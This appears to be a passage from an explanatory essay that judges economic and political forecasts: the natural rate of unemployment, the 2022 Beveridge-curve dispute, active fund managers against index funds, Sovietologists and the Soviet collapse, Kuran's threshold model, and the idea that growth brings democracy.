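Economists can't observe the natural rate of unemployment directly and usually infer it from past inflation. If inflation rises unexpectedly, they can keep the theory and conclude that the natural rate was higher than they thought, much as Marxists can attribute a rise in profits to countervailing tendencies. In 1997 Douglas Staiger, James Stock and Mark Watson estimated, with 95% confidence, that the American natural rate in 1990 was between 5.1 and 7.7%. In 2012 most Federal Reserve officials put the long-run unemployment rate between 5.2 and 6%. By the end of 2019 they had lowered their typical estimate to 4.1%, because unemployment had dropped to 3.5% without much inflation. This uncertainty helps explain why forecasts from Phillips curves have often been little or no more accurate than assuming that inflation will not change.

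High unemployment may also raise the natural rate itself, an effect called hysteresis. People out of work for years can lose skills and contacts, and employers may then ignore them when setting wages. In Britain unemployment stayed above 11% from 1983 to 1986, but inflation remained between about 3 and 6% instead of falling steadily. If hysteresis is strong, a central bank that causes a recession does lasting damage, contrary to Friedman's claim that monetary policy can't affect unemployment in the long run.

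In *Should We Reject the Natural Rate Hypothesis?* (2018), Blanchard reviewed the evidence against the claim that monetary policy does not affect the natural rate of unemployment, and against the separate claim that there is no lasting trade-off between inflation and how far unemployment is from that rate. He found the evidence against each suggestive but not conclusive, and advised policymakers to keep both as working assumptions. Few economists have returned to the 1960 view that policymakers can permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Lucas found in 1973 that countries with high inflation did not have lower unemployment, and Hall and Sargent think half a century of evidence from many countries supports Friedman's long-run claim.

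### The soft-landing dispute of 2022

In June 2022 American consumer prices were 9.1% higher than a year earlier, and economists disagreed about whether the Federal Reserve could bring inflation down without a recession (a "soft landing"). The argument was about the Beveridge curve, the tendency for unemployment to rise when job vacancies fall. Blanchard, Domash and Summers (2022), in *Bad news for the Fed from the Beveridge space*, pointed out that the United States had never substantially reduced vacancies without higher unemployment. They also estimated that the natural rate of unemployment had risen by about 1.3 percentage points since before the pandemic, and concluded that reducing inflation would require higher unemployment.

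Figura and Waller (2022) disagreed in *What does the Beveridge curve tell us about the likelihood of a soft landing?*, arguing that the curve is steep when vacancies are unusually plentiful. Employers can then withdraw many job advertisements without hiring many fewer people, because there are too few job seekers to fill the posts anyway. Waller was a governor of the Federal Reserve, so he was defending his own institution's policy.

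The standard model of hiring shows why they could disagree so much. It assumes that the number of hires depends on unemployment raised to a power η and vacancies raised to the power 1 − η. Suppose vacancies fall from 7.4% to 4.9% of all jobs, unemployment starts at 3.6% and workers leave their jobs at a constant rate. Unemployment then rises to about 5.3% if η is 0.5, but only to about 4.2% if η is 0.7. In a later paper for the Federal Reserve's annual Jackson Hole conference, Eggertsson found that the dispute depended heavily on the value of η, which economists have not agreed on.

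By July 2024 the vacancy rate had fallen from 7.4% to 4.9%, while unemployment had risen by only half a point, according to Payden & Rygel's *US job openings and unemployment* (2024), a note from an investment firm. Inflation had dropped to about 3%. Figura and Waller were right about the Beveridge curve, and the pessimists had relied too heavily on a historical pattern that included few periods with so many vacancies.

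The outcome is weaker evidence about the Phillips curve, because inflation also fell as energy prices dropped and supply chains recovered from the pandemic. Ben Bernanke and Blanchard concluded in 2023 that such price shocks had caused most of the initial surge, not an overheated labour market. Ball, Leigh and Mishra (2022) had written that the cost of reducing inflation would depend largely on two things, one being whether the Beveridge curve returned to its pre-pandemic position. That conditional forecast held up better than a firm prediction of either a recession or a soft landing, although it gave the Federal Reserve less guidance at the time.

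## Efficient markets and the performance of active fund managers

The efficient market hypothesis holds that share prices already reflect the available information. Economists used it to predict that professional stock-pickers would, on average and after costs, earn less than an index fund, which holds the shares in an index such as the S&P 500. Thousands of investment funds report their returns every year, so there is plenty of data to test this forecast, and it has held up very well. It is less clear how strongly this supports the hypothesis, because part of the forecast follows from arithmetic and would come true even if share prices did not reflect the available information.

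### Two arguments for the same forecast

The theory took shape in papers by Paul Samuelson in 1965 and by Eugene Fama, a Chicago economist, in 1970. Suppose everyone knows that a share will be worth $110 in a year, and investors want a 10% return for holding something that risky. They will pay $100 for it today. If the company then announces a discovery that raises next year's value to $121, buyers will bid the price up to $110 at once, and anyone who buys later will earn the usual 10%. In general:

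price today = expected value next year ÷ (1 + required return)

In an efficient market, prices respond to news, which nobody can predict. Fama distinguished three versions of the efficient market hypothesis, in which prices reflect only past prices, all public information, or private information as well. The forecast about fund managers depends on the version about public information, and on the additional assumptions that managers rarely know anything private and that they cost more than an index fund. Managers can be clever and the forecast can still hold, because competition between clever managers removes the bargains.

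William Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming anything about information. He defined passive investors as those who hold every stock in a market in proportion to its market value, and active investors as everyone else. If the market returns 8%, passive investors earn 8% before costs. The two groups together own the whole market, so active investors must also average 8% before costs. If active investors pay fees of 1% and passive investors pay 0.1%, their average returns after fees are 7.0% and 7.9%, respectively. Over 30 years, $10,000 grows to about $76,000 at the lower rate and $98,000 at the higher one.

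Sharpe wrote that the equality between the average active return and the market's return depends only on "the laws of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division". If active investors bid a fashionable company up to ten times its proper value, those who sold in time would profit at the expense of other active investors, and the average active return would still equal the market's.

Sharpe's arithmetic covers all active investors, weighted by how much money they have, and professional funds are only some of them. He noted that professionals as a group could beat the index if amateurs did badly enough. This was possible in the 1950s, when households owned most American shares. Predicting that professionals would trail the index therefore required a reason to think they could not profit enough from amateurs' mistakes. The efficient market hypothesis provided one, since it implies that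 prices leave few mistakes to exploit.

### Separating luck from skill

The evidence is older than the theory. In 1933 the American economist Alfred Cowles examined about 7,500 share recommendations that 16 financial services had made since 1928. The recommended shares did worse than the average share by 1.43% a year, and those picked by 20 fire insurance companies did worse by 1.20%. Cowles concluded that even the best records "more probably were results of chance" (quoted in Ganti 2026, *Measuring the Managers*).

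Michael Jensen's *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964* (1968) compared 115 mutual funds with passive portfolios of equal risk. On average, the funds trailed by about 1.1% a year after expenses and 0.4% before them. Three did significantly better than their benchmark, but Jensen estimated that chance alone would have produced five or six. Extrapolating these results would have given the same forecast as efficient-market theory. Few investors acted on that forecast, and ordinary American savers could not buy an index fund until 1976.

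Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser challenged the consensus in 1993, reporting that winning funds had "hot hands" and kept winning for a while, and that an investor could have used this to earn an extra 10% a year after allowing for risk. In a 1997 reply (abstract reprinted in Sewell's *Fund Performance*), Mark Carhart found that the winning funds mostly just happened to hold shares that had risen over the past year. Such shares tend to keep rising for some months, a pattern called momentum. The main persistence he could not explain was among the worst funds, which continued to do badly.

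Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, looked for evidence of skill in the long-run records of 3,156 American funds from 1984 to 2006. They first treated the funds as one large portfolio. After expenses, it trailed comparable passive investments by 0.8% to 1.1% a year, depending on the benchmark. Before expenses, its annual return was within 0.2 percentage points of theirs, so funds as a group neither gained from other investors nor lost to them.

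They then asked whether good and bad managers might be cancelling each other out. They subtracted each fund's average gain or loss against its benchmark from its monthly returns, creating an artificial history in which no fund was better than another. They drew months at random from that history 10,000 times and recorded how widely the funds' results spread by luck alone. They measured each result as a fund's average gain divided by its margin of error, so a short lucky streak counted for little.

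| | Luck alone | Actual, after expenses | Actual, before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund at the 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Fund at the 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |

Before expenses, the best funds did better than luck would explain and the worst did worse, so some managers have skill and others reduce their funds' returns. Fama and French estimated that, before expenses, about 16% of funds could beat their benchmark by more than 1.25% a year, and about 2% by more than 2.5%. After expenses, even the fund at the 95th percentile did slightly worse than a lucky fund with just enough skill to cover its costs.

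Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that the method often fails to detect good managers when some exist, while a rival method finds them too often. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to British funds and found with each that the average manager failed to outperform after fees. Wermers found that the shares American funds held beat the market by 1.3% a year, but investors' returns trailed it by 1%. Expenses and trading costs accounted for 1.6 points of the 2.3-point gap, and the funds' cash and bonds accounted for the other 0.7.

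### The scorecards for 2025 and 2026

S&P Dow Jones Indices has published SPIVA, a scorecard of active funds, since 2002. S&P earns money by licensing its indices to index funds, so it benefits when active managers look bad. In 2025, 79% of active American funds that buy large companies trailed the S&P 500, and according to Ganti, who works for S&P, most such funds have beaten it in only three of the last 25 years. In *Active Management's Persistent Failure*, Swedroe, who favours passive investing, quotes SPIVA's finding that 95% of all active American share funds trailed their index over the 20 years to 2025.

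The research firm Morningstar also sells indices, but it compares active funds with index funds after fees. This is fairer than comparing them with an index, because nobody can invest in an index for free. Its *US Active/Passive Barometer* (Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara, 2026) reports that 38% of active funds beat their passive counterparts in 2025 and 21% did so over ten years. Over the decade, 31% of the cheapest fifth of active funds beat their passive counterparts, compared with 17% of the most expensive fifth.

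Fund results over a few months vary too much to measure managers' skill. In the first half of 2025, 54% of large-company funds trailed their benchmark, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2025* (2025), but 79% did over the full year. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports 67% for the first half of 2026. Among small-company funds, 41% trailed in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026), and 69% in the first half of 2026. This increase came from the funds' holdings rather than a sudden loss of skill. Many small-company funds also hold some larger companies, which helped when large companies did best in 2025 and hurt when small ones did best in 2026. Morningstar (2026) puts the success rate for all active funds at just over 40% in the year to June 2026.

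Unsuccessful funds are more likely to close, so a researcher who looks only at survivors will overrate managers. Morningstar counted 383 active funds in its main large-company category at the start of 2016. Over the following decade, 62% survived, and 8% of the original funds both survived and beat their passive rivals. Among the survivors alone, the success rate was 13%. S&P and Morningstar both avoid this bias by calculating the success rate as a share of all the funds that existed at the start.

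Counting every closed fund as a failure can exaggerate how many funds trail the index. In *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*, which counts closed funds this way, Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty found that 87% of equity funds trailed over ten years after fees and 71% before fees. They concluded that fees alone can't explain the result. But suppose no manager has any skill, fees take 1% a year, luck moves each fund about 5 percentage points above or below the index in a typical year, and 38% of funds close within ten years. The percentage counted as trailing would then depend on which funds close.

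| | Before fees | After fees |
|---|---|---|
| Only trailing funds close | 50% | 74% |
| Closures have nothing to do with results | 69% | 84% |
| S&P's figures for 2016–2025 | 71% | 87% |

S&P's figures are only slightly worse than the upper end of this range, and trading costs could easily explain the difference, so the figures don't show that managers are worse than chance. The comparison is rough because S&P had fees and returns for different numbers of funds.

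A count of funds is also a poor guide to the average dollar, which is what Sharpe's arithmetic describes. In 2025, 82.5% of the funds in S&P's core large-company group trailed the index. But Ganti gives their average return, weighted by size, as 19.7%, when the S&P 500 returned 17.9%. A few very large funds had done well. Morningstar's ten-year figures also differ widely between markets:

| Type of fund | Active funds that succeeded | Average active dollar against average passive dollar, per year |
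|---|---|---|
| US large growth companies | 3.6% | −2.2 points |
| US large companies, blend | 8.1% | −1.3 |
| US large value companies | 20.3% | +0.1 |
| Emerging markets | 29.1% | +0.1 |
| High-yield bonds | 39.1% | +0.4 |
| Global property companies | 46.2% | +1.1 |

The average actively managed dollar outperformed passive funds in eight of Morningstar's twenty categories. This is consistent with Sharpe's rule, because funds can gain at the expense of investors outside the sample or hold assets from outside their category. The forecast about professionals is therefore an empirical claim, and it has been much more reliable for funds that invest in large American companies than for bond or property funds.

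If some managers are skilled, past winners should tend to win again. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues report that 4.5% of the large-company funds in the top half in 2021 stayed there for each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. They take this as evidence of luck. But 49% of the top half in 2023 stayed there for two more years, about double the 25% expected by chance. Funds with similar holdings tend to win and lose together, which makes both results hard to interpret. Among small-company funds in the top quarter for 2016 to 2020, 58% dropped to the bottom quarter over the next five years, compared with no more than about a quarter expected from luck alone.

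Warren Buffett made the best-known wager on the forecast, against Ted Seides of the investment firm Protégé Partners. Buffett backed an S&P 500 index fund, and Seides chose five funds that each invested in many hedge funds. From 2008 to 2017 the index fund gained 126%, while Seides's five funds gained between 3% and 88%, with an average of 36%. Investors in these funds paid fees both to the hedge funds and to the firms that picked them. But hedge funds usually take less stock-market risk, and Seides's five lost less in the crash of 2008, so the long rise in share prices that followed favoured Buffett. The bet covered a single decade, like the Simon–Ehrlich wager, and the fund studies are much better evidence.

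### Objections to the theory and to the arithmetic

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't reflect all information if information costs money. An analyst who spends $50,000 investigating a company has to earn at least that much by trading on what she learns. If the price already reflected what she learned, she would earn nothing and stop doing the research. Other analysts would stop too, and the price could no longer reflect their findings. Prices must therefore stay wrong enough for analysts to recover the cost of the research that corrects them. This rules out perfect efficiency but leaves a weaker and more believable claim, that bargains exist and are worth roughly what it costs to find them.

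Jonathan Berk and Richard Green showed in 2004 that even skilled managers may earn their investors no more than the index. Suppose a manager can beat the index by 3% a year with a small fund, loses 0.2 points of that for every $100 million she manages because large trades move prices, and charges a 1% fee. With $200 million, her investors beat the index by 1.6%. Others notice and send her money until the fund reaches $1 billion. She then beats the index by only 1% before fees, so she collects $10 million a year and her investors just match the index. On this view, poor fund returns are weak evidence on whether prices are efficient.

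Berk and Green's model implies that investors should break even after costs. Fama and French find that investors lose, and they reject most of the model's predictions about returns. They add that the model's investors beat the market as a group before costs, which is impossible for all investors together under Sharpe's arithmetic. The model could still describe mutual funds if the funds profit at the expense of investors outside the industry. In 2015 Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that the average fund took about $3.2 million a year from markets in this way. Their measure counts the manager's fee as part of the gain, so the estimate can be right even though savers would have been better off in an index fund.

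Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, pointed out that Sharpe's arithmetic assumes the market portfolio never changes. But companies issue and buy back shares, and index providers add and drop companies, so passive investors have to trade, often with active investors who can choose their price. Suppose each group owns half the market, and passive investors replace 5% of their holdings a year and lose 2% on each replacement. They then earn 7.9% before fees instead of 8%, and active investors earn 8.1%. After fees the returns are 7.8% and 7.1%, so passive investors' lead shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to 0.7. Sharpe had said in a footnote that such events did not affect the principle. Pedersen showed that they do, although the losses would have to be several times larger than in this example to eliminate that lead.

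The last difficulty, which concerns only the theory, is that any test of efficiency also tests a model of how much a share should have earned for its risk. Economists need such a model to say that a share earned too much. Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem. In Fama and French's data, for example, shares that had recently done well beat those that had done poorly by 0.79% a month before trading costs, a pattern known as momentum. Either investors could have profited from past prices, which contradicts even the mildest version of the hypothesis, or the shares that had done well were riskier in some way that economists have not identified, an explanation that defenders of the hypothesis can always choose.

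The forecast about funds is less exposed to this problem, since Fama and French found a similar shortfall under each of their three models of risk, and a saver choosing between two funds can compare their returns. A few pricing errors can also be identified without a model of risk. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm and planned to give the rest to its shareholders, about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share, so a 3Com share should have cost at least one and a half times as much as a Palm share. On the first day of trading Palm closed at $95 and 3Com at $82. The obvious trade was to bet against Palm, but few investors could borrow Palm shares, so the mispricing lasted for weeks and most professionals made nothing from it.

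### What the theory added

Most of the shortfall follows from arithmetic. The funds Fama and French studied trailed the market by roughly the amount of their expenses, as would any group of investors that together held something close to the market, however wrong prices were. The efficient market hypothesis correctly predicted that professionals would be such a group, rather than profit at the expense of amateurs. It also predicted that few managers would reliably beat the market, which was nearly right, since some managers have skill but it seldom earns more than it costs. This record gives little support to the theory's larger claim that prices are correct. Over the long run, an index fund has been a better choice than most managers, even though Palm's price was plainly wrong.

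## Sovietology and the collapse of the Soviet Union

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 surprised most Sovietologists, the Western scholars and intelligence analysts who studied the country. They had only one case to study, and it was secretive. They made separate forecasts about the size and growth of the Soviet economy and about whether the state would last. By the late 1960s, many had explained why growth was slowing and would probably continue to slow, but few expected the state to break up.

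### Measuring an economy without market prices

The Soviet government rewarded factory managers for meeting output targets, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. A factory could also alter a tractor slightly, call it a new model and charge 30% more, and official statisticians might count the price increase as extra output. In the 1940s the American economist Abram Bergson began reconstructing the Soviet accounts, and the CIA later took over the work. Noren explains in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that the agency's analysts searched Soviet handbooks, journals and newspapers for evidence of what each part of the economy produced. They estimated each sector's growth separately, then combined the results using weights based on the cost of labour and capital instead of official prices.

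This removed much of the hidden inflation but could not fully allow for quality. A tractor that breaks down within a month may count as much as one that lasts ten years, and the hours people spend queuing for shoes don't appear at all. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, compares three sets of figures for yearly growth:

| Source | 1960s | Early 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Official Soviet statistics | 6 to 8% | 3.5% |
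| CIA | Nearly 5% | Under 2% |
| Grigorii Khanin | About 4% | Under 1% |

In 1987 the Soviet economist Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin caused a sensation by arguing that national income had grown six- or sevenfold since 1928, whereas official figures implied about ninetyfold. But for 1950 to 1987, Khanin's estimate of average growth was 3.8% a year, the same as the CIA's. His estimates, the CIA's and the official figures all show growth slowing.

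Economists disagreed far more about the economy's size. Estimates of Soviet income per head in the late 1980s ranged from 12% to 57% of the American level. Part of the difficulty was choosing which country's prices to use. Suppose the United States makes 100 tons of steel and 100 cars, and the Soviet Union makes 100 tons of steel and 20 cars. At American prices, if a car costs as much as a ton of steel, Soviet output is 120 ÷ 200, or 60% of American output. At Soviet prices, if cars are scarce and cost four times as much as a ton of steel, Soviet output is 180 ÷ 500, or 36% of American output. The CIA took the geometric mean of the two results, which here is 46%.

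Most of the remaining disagreement was about how much to deduct for shoddy goods and empty shops. Economists who had emigrated from the Soviet Union tended to deduct more. Igor Birman, who left in the 1970s, estimated Soviet consumption per person at between a fifth and a quarter of the American level, while the CIA estimated about a third.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan accused the CIA of making the Soviet economy look three times its real size. Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, thinks the agency's estimates were probably too high, but by much less than that. In 1984 the CIA put Soviet output at 55% of American output. Harrison uses a later estimate that Soviet income per head was 31% of the American level in 1990, which implies total output of about 36%, since the Soviet Union had more people. After allowing for the different dates, the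 CIA's figure still looks perhaps a third too high, which is a serious error but far smaller than the one Moynihan alleged.

### Two forecasts from the same growth theory

In the late 1950s American officials took seriously the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boast that his country would overtake the United States in output per head by about 1970. Paul Samuelson's best-selling economics textbook raised a similar prospect. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), the 1961 edition put Soviet output at about half of American output and suggested that Soviet output could overtake American output as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. The Soviet economy would have had to grow about three percentage points a year faster than the American one to meet the earlier date, and about two points faster to meet the later one. The 1980 edition moved the dates to 2002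 and 2012.

Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that other textbooks made the same mistake between 1960 and 1980. They described the Soviet economy as growing faster than the American one, yet gave the same ratio between the sizes of the two economies for twenty years. Readers could have noticed the contradiction by comparing editions. Levy and Peart attribute the optimism partly to the textbooks' assumption that both economies used their resources efficiently, which left out the institutions that made them different.

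Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* reprints the economist Brad DeLong's more charitable explanation, which is that economists knew central planning was inefficient but saw no reason for the proportional efficiency gap to widen. If the gap stayed the same, a government that forced its people to invest much more of their income might still catch up.

Bergson worked with the same kind of theory and came to doubt this in the 1960s. A simple version, with weights that Noren uses as an example, is:

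output growth = 0.75 × labour growth + 0.25 × capital growth + productivity growth

If a country invests a constant share of its income, its capital stock eventually grows only as fast as its output. Long-run growth then equals productivity growth divided by 0.75, plus labour growth. Doubling the share of income invested would raise output by about a quarter in the long run, but growth would then return to its old rate. To sustain rapid growth, the government would have to keep raising the share invested, leaving a shrinking share for consumers.

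The forecast therefore depended on productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined. In 1967 the CIA estimated that productivity growth had fallen from 2.8% a year in the late 1950s to 0.6% in the early 1960s. If the labour force grows by 1% a year, the formula gives long-run growth of 4.7% at the earlier rate and 1.8% at the later one. Economists also had reasons to expect no recovery. Soviet industry had already copied the simpler foreign technologies, and planners were much less able to manage a complex modern economy than to organise steel production.

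The forecast that Soviet growth would slow was a good theory-driven forecast, especially in the 1960s, when growth still looked respectable. In 1977 the CIA said that growth would almost inevitably fall to between 2 and 3.5% a year in the 1980s, but by then anyone extending the trend would have said much the same. Growth was about 2%, according to the CIA's own later estimates. The agency also forecast in 1977 that Soviet oil production would peak by the early 1980s at no more than 600 million tonnes a year and then fall sharply. This more specific forecast did worse. Production was 616 million tonnes in 1983 and 624 million in 1987, because the government had shifted more resources to Siberia than the analysts expected.

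Moynihan's 1990 claim that the intelligence agencies had kept reporting that the Soviet economy was "soaring" is false for any time after the early 1960s. In January 1964 the CIA called a press conference to announce that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5%. In a defence of its record, the CIA counted 86 unclassified papers that its analysts published in congressional volumes between 1962 and 1987, in addition to its annual public reports. Trachtenberg adds that Moynihan's own figures in 1979 were similar to the agency's and may have come from it.

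### Why scholars expected the state to last

Many governments survive decades of poor growth, so a slowdown doesn't imply a collapse. Harrison concludes that the Soviet economy in 1982 had serious problems but was "not yet a hopeless case". Scholars needed a theory of Soviet politics to forecast whether the state would survive.

*Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (Lipset and Bence, 1994) describes two models that dominated the field. Until about 1970 most scholars used the totalitarian model, in which a single party controls every organisation, watches the population and uses terror and propaganda to prevent opposition. According to this model, people might hate the regime, but nobody inside it could overthrow it. Many younger scholars rejected this model after spending time in the Soviet Union. They developed a pluralist model, in which ministries, regions and professions pressed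 their interests and the leadership balanced them. This model gave no reason to expect collapse, because the government could adjust to these competing interests. Jerry Hough, a leading pluralist, wrote in the late 1970s that any future change was "highly likely to retain the framework of the present system".

Scholars thus reached the same forecast from nearly opposite premises, and their agreement probably made the forecast look better supported than it was. International relations theorists also failed to foresee the end of the Cold War. In 1987 almost all Western experts still expected Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, to keep his reforms within the Communist system.

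William Odom, an American general and Soviet specialist, came closest to predicting how the collapse would happen. He wrote that if Gorbachev wanted fundamental change, his chances of controlling it were "virtually nil". He was right about this, but he assumed that a Soviet leader would see the danger too, and inferred that Gorbachev must want something more limited. Noren's account of the following years fits Odom's warning. Partial reforms weakened central planning before markets could replace it, and greater freedom of speech let people complain openly about shortages. A fall in oil prices after 1985 and several bad harvests made matters worse.

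The intelligence agencies made the same mistake in the mid-1980s. In 1984 the CIA thought it unlikely that the slowdown would lead to widespread unrest or significant liberalisation by 1990. In 1985 the agencies jointly estimated that the country's troubles would not threaten the Kremlin's political control over the next five years "and for the foreseeable future". Berkowitz and Richelson's *The CIA Vindicated* defends the estimate by pointing out that the five years ended just before the collapse. But the estimate was not limited to those five years, and by 1990 the Communist Party had already given up its legal monopoly on power.

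The record of the US intelligence agencies is much easier to defend for the Soviet Union's last two years. In September 1989 the CIA warned of continuing crises and larger-scale instability, and the White House secretly set up a group to plan for Gorbachev's fall. In November 1990, thirteen months before the Soviet Union was dissolved, the agencies jointly wrote that "the Soviet Union as we have known it is finished". By then they were relying mainly on current events rather than theory.

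### The people who expected a collapse

Several writers did better, and they started from very different premises.

| Forecaster | Reasoning | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ludwig von Mises, 1920 | Planners can't calculate costs without market prices | None |
| Andrei Amalrik, 1970 | A decaying regime, national minorities and war with China | Around 1984 |
| Emmanuel Todd, 1976 | Rising infant mortality and a failing economy | Within 10 to 30 years |
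| Bernard Levin, 1977 | Loyal officials who privately no longer believe | 14 July 1989, "for neatness' sake" |
| Moynihan, 1979–80 | Stagnation, rising death rates and ethnic tension | Possibly the 1980s |
| Randall Collins, 1980 | An overextended empire | Within 30 to 50 years |

The Austrian economist Mises argued that when the state owns all the factories, nobody buys or sells machinery, so planners have no prices with which to judge whether a railway is worth the steel it uses. This implies waste, and the Soviet economy had plenty of it, but output can still grow in a wasteful economy, as Soviet output did for decades. *Postwar Russian Economic Growth* (Harrison 2003) reports that output per head rose by 2.5% a year between 1961 and 1980, close to the American rate. Greece and Spain, which started from similar incomes, managed 5% or more. Mises was right that planning performs worse than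 markets, but his theory doesn't predict when a wasteful economy would bring down a government.

Amalrik, a Soviet dissident, was right about the regime's weakness and about nationalism, but the war with China that he expected to destroy it never came. Todd, a young French demographer, noticed that Soviet infant mortality had risen, which was almost unheard of in an industrial country. The American demographer Murray Feshbach later documented the same trend and found that male life expectancy had fallen from 67 years in 1964 to about 62 in 1982. It was hard to reconcile these figures with a healthy society, but no one could tell from them that the state was about to fall.

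Levin, a columnist for the London *Times*, described the process best. He predicted that there would be no fighting in the streets and that obedient officials who had admitted the truth to themselves would rise to the Politburo and begin the change. He deserves no credit for getting the year right, because he chose 1989 for the bicentenary of the French Revolution after saying that guessing a date was useless.

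Collins, an American sociologist, had the most explicit theory. He argued that states gain from having more people and resources than their rivals, and from lying at the edge of a region, where they face fewer enemies. As they expand, they lose the advantage of location and have to defend longer borders against more opponents. The cost strains the state's finances, the elite splits, and the central government loses control of its outlying regions. Collins thought the Soviet Union had reached this point, and named the Baltic, Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia among the areas it would lose. He had trouble getting his essay on the subject into a journal and published it in a book in 1986.

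In 1995 Collins assessed his forecast in the *American Journal of Sociology* and presented it as evidence that sociologists can predict such events with a sound theory and accurate data. He had published it in advance, and he was right about what would break away. His timing was less impressive. According to *Two forecasts by Randall Collins* (Tsirel 2017), he predicted a collapse within the next 30 to 50 years, and it took eleven. If Collins meant only that it would come by 2030, the forecast was easier to get right than it looks, because a state with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has a 64% chance of doing so within fifty years.

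The mechanism is uncertain too. The CIA estimated that defence took 14 to 16% of Soviet output throughout 1960 to 1990. The burden was heavy, as Collins's theory requires, but steady, so it can't explain why the state fell in 1991 rather than 1975. Sanderson (1995), writing on a sociologists' mailing list, accepted that Collins had made a genuine prediction but thought it might have been luck.

None of these forecasts combined a firm date, the right event and the right cause. Todd and Collins predicted the event and gave wide time ranges that included it. Moynihan said in January 1980 that the breakup of the Soviet empire "might well be" the defining event of the 1980s. If the empire includes Eastern Europe, he was right by a few weeks, though he had stated only a possibility.

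Many other forecasts of Soviet collapse were wrong. Lenin doubted that his government could survive without revolutions in the West. In *A Test of the News* (1920), Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz counted 91 times in two years that *The New York Times* had reported that the Bolshevik regime was near collapse or had already collapsed. In June 1941, American military planners expected Germany to defeat the Soviet Union within about three months. Nobody has compiled a full list of such forecasts, so nobody can calculate their success rate. But someone who predicted every year that the Soviet state would survive the next twelve months would have been wrong once in about 74 years.

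### How hidden opinions make revolutions unpredictable

The economist Timur Kuran proposed a reason why even a sound theory of revolution might not predict when one will happen. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) starts from the fact that people who dislike a dictatorship usually hide it, because speaking out is dangerous. Each person has a threshold, the percentage of the population that must already be protesting before they will join. The threshold falls if the person comes to hate the government more or fear it less.

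Suppose a society has ten people with these thresholds:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person protests whatever anyone else does, so 10% of the population is protesting. Everyone else will join only if at least 20% are protesting, so the protest doesn't grow. But if one of the two people with a threshold of 20 has a bad day at a government office and their threshold falls to 10, they join and bring the total to 20%. The other person with a threshold of 20 then joins, bringing it to 30%, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting, all but the person with a threshold of 100.

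If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same bad day would have produced two protesters and no revolution. Before that day, an observer would have seen one protester in both societies. To tell the two societies apart, a forecaster would have to know thresholds that people have good reason to conceal and foresee the small event that lowers one of them. The secret police face much the same problem, as do the protesters, who can't know how many of their neighbours are waiting for somebody else to go first.

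Under Kuran's model, a theorist can therefore be right about the pressure on a government and still have no idea when it will fall. An analyst in 1980 might reasonably have thought that the Soviet Union was likely to break up within fifty years, with about a 2% chance in any particular year. Most Sovietologists gave no such probabilities, although Tetlock later asked experts for them on Soviet questions.

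Kuran applied the model to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*, where it fits well. In Leipzig, East Germany, the crowds at the Monday demonstrations grew from several thousand in late September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October and well over 200,000 two weeks later. The model fits the Soviet Union less closely, because there the change began with Gorbachev and his colleagues. *Macrohistory* (Collins 1999) argues that revolutions start at the top, with a state running out of money, which describes the Soviet case better. But officials hide their opinions too. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982, reportedly had quotations from Marx cut from his speeches because nobody would believe he had read them.

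The weakness of Kuran's explanation is that it can fit almost any outcome. If a hated government survives, the thresholds must have been too high, and if it falls, one of them must have dropped. Researchers can test parts of the explanation, such as whether people are more critical in anonymous surveys than in public. But they still could not use the answers to predict the year of a revolution, because of two societies with almost identical answers, one might end up with two protesters and the other with nine.

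## Modernization, secularization and the end of history

Many social scientists have believed that economic development pushes every society in much the same direction. Modernization theory predicts that people will want democracy as they become richer and better educated, and secularization theory predicts that they will also lose interest in religion. In 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall fell, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy no longer had a serious rival as an ideal. These forecasts have looked right in some regions and decades and wrong in others, so they are harder to score than a forecast of famine by 1975.

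### Whether growth creates democracy or protects it

The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset set out the political argument in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959). Among European and English-speaking countries, stable democracies had an average income of $695 per person, compared with $308 in the others. Lipset thought better-off workers could wait for gradual reform and so found extremists less attractive. A large middle class would support moderate parties, and educated people would tolerate their opponents. Politicians in rich countries could also earn a good living after losing an election, so they would have less reason to refuse to leave office.

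Lipset warned that growth would not necessarily spread democracy, but many later writers took his theory as a forecast that it would. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, pointed out that rich countries could be mostly democratic for either of two reasons. Growth might bring down dictatorships, or it might only protect democracies that had arisen for other reasons, such as defeat in war or a dictator's death. In the long run:

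share of democracies = chance a dictatorship becomes a democracy ÷ (that chance + chance a democracy falls)

Suppose that each year 2% of dictatorships become democracies, whatever their income, while 12% of democracies fall in poor countries and 0.1% in rich ones. Eventually 14% of poor countries and 95% of rich ones will be democracies, even though getting richer doesn't make a dictatorship more likely to become a democracy.

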